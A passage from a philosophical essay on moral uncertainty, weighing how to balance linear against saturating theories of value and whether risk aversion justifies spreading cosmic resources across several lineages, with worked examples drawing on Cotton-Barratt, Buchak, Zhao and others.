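Large weights also allow theories that hardly anyone believes to determine what someone should do. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism, but has a 0.0001 per cent credence in a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both views agree about the value of a life, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people. The effect is milder for linear value with a weight of 10,000, but a credence of 0.02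 per cent in it is still enough to rule out the hedge in the second example.

Someone might answer that a theory cannot be treated unfairly. If one theory really implies that more is at stake, reducing its weight to give the others equal influence misrepresents it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal influence has any bearing on how theories truly compare. They are more confident that it is useful as a decision rule, either because it stops extreme theories from dominating decisions or because no true comparison exists.

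Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a further objection in a footnote to the Forethought essay. Before learning anything about the actual world, someone with unbounded values would most want influence in worlds where far more value can be created than in ours. Suppose one person with linear values and one with saturating values bargain before they know whether the reachable universe is the size of ours or a million times larger. Each starts with half the influence in both cases. The person with linear values would gladly give up all influence over the small universe for one extra percentage point in the large one. If the small universe is worth one unit of value, they lose half a unit there and gain 10,000 units in the large one. The person with saturating values would gladly accept too, and would then make all the decisions in a universe like ours.

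Nobody made that bargain, so it is unclear why it should bind anyone. But equalising variance can have a similar effect. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend measuring variance with the probabilities a person would hold before seeing any evidence, and those might well allow for much larger universes. If the variance example above included a one per cent chance that the reachable universe is a million times larger, nearly all the variance under linear value would come from that case. The weight on linear value in our own universe would fall from 5 to about 1/20,000, and the threshold in the second example would fall from 74 per cent to about 0.003 per cent.

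The same method can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on which universes it includes. A hedge that loses very little if value is linear is much easier to defend than one that loses a lot, because the case for it depends less on a disputed scale.

### Can caution justify spreading under linear value?

Some people would prefer ten small chances to one large one even though they don't believe in saturation. They accept that twice as many flourishing galaxies contain twice as much good, but they don't want to stake everything on one lineage. On the scale defined by gambles, this attitude to risk would already show up as a curved value function. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that separates attitudes to risk from the value of outcomes by dropping one of the consistency conditions behind that scale.

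Expected value weights each possible improvement by its probability. Buchak's theory allows a cautious person to give unlikely improvements less weight than that. They might square the probabilities, so that a 10 per cent chance of doing better counts as 1 per cent. This is the same as judging a gamble by the average result of the worse of two independent tries.

A single lineage with a one in ten chance of being good is then worth 0.1², or 0.01. With ten lineages, the 65 per cent chance that at least a tenth of the cosmos goes to good use counts as 42 per cent, the 26 per cent chance of at least two tenths counts as 7 per cent, and so on. Each step is worth 0.1, so the total is

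0.1 × (0.424 + 0.070 + 0.005 + …) = 0.050

Ten lineages are five times as good as one by this standard, and four times as good if dividing the cosmos wastes 20 per cent of it. But the careful lineage in the second example is worth 0.3², or 0.09, so even this cautious person should prefer it to ten rivals, or to a hundred, which would be worth only about 0.083. Caution about value can justify accepting some loss to spread resources, but it is a much weaker reason than early saturation.

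Philosophers dispute whether such caution is reasonable in moral decisions. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, considers a disease that has infected 1,000 people. One response has an even chance of saving everyone or no one, and another is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the second. But in a series of 100 independent choices like this, always taking the risk would save more people about 97.2 per cent of the time. Zhao argues that all but extraordinarily cautious people would prefer the risky policy for a long series, and that they should make each choice as part of the best series.

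That argument has little force when the choice is how to divide the cosmos. Zhao excludes series in which one decision far outweighs all the others, and few decisions fit that description better than this one. Zhao also accepts that the argument doesn't extend to uncertainty about which moral theory is true, because the answer is the same on every occasion, so the errors of someone who backs the wrong values don't average out over many decisions.

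*Should we give to more than one charity?* (Snowden 2019) offers an objection to caution that doesn't depend on repetition. People may be cautious with their own welfare, but they should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. This seems persuasive for future inhabitants of the cosmos. Any particular galaxy has a 10 per cent chance of going to good use whether one lineage holds everything or ten lineages divide it. Dividing resources makes it less likely that no galaxy goes to good use, but it doesn't improve the prospects of anyone who might live in one, so a defender of caution has to explain why avoiding total failure matters in itself.

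Caution also loses most of its effect if the rest of the universe contains a large and uncertain amount of good. Suppose again that the amount elsewhere is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 times what our civilisation could create. The person who squares probabilities and cares about the total would then value one lineage at about 0.099 and ten at about 0.100. The hedge is still worth more, but wasting even 2 per cent of the resources would cancel its advantage.

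Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, concludes more generally that moral decisions should be risk-neutral under evidential decision theory, given some plausible empirical assumptions. If many distant civilisations choose as we do, our choice is evidence about a long series of choices, so the averaging that Zhao relies on becomes relevant again. But if those civilisations all back the same mistaken values, they would still all fail, however many there are.
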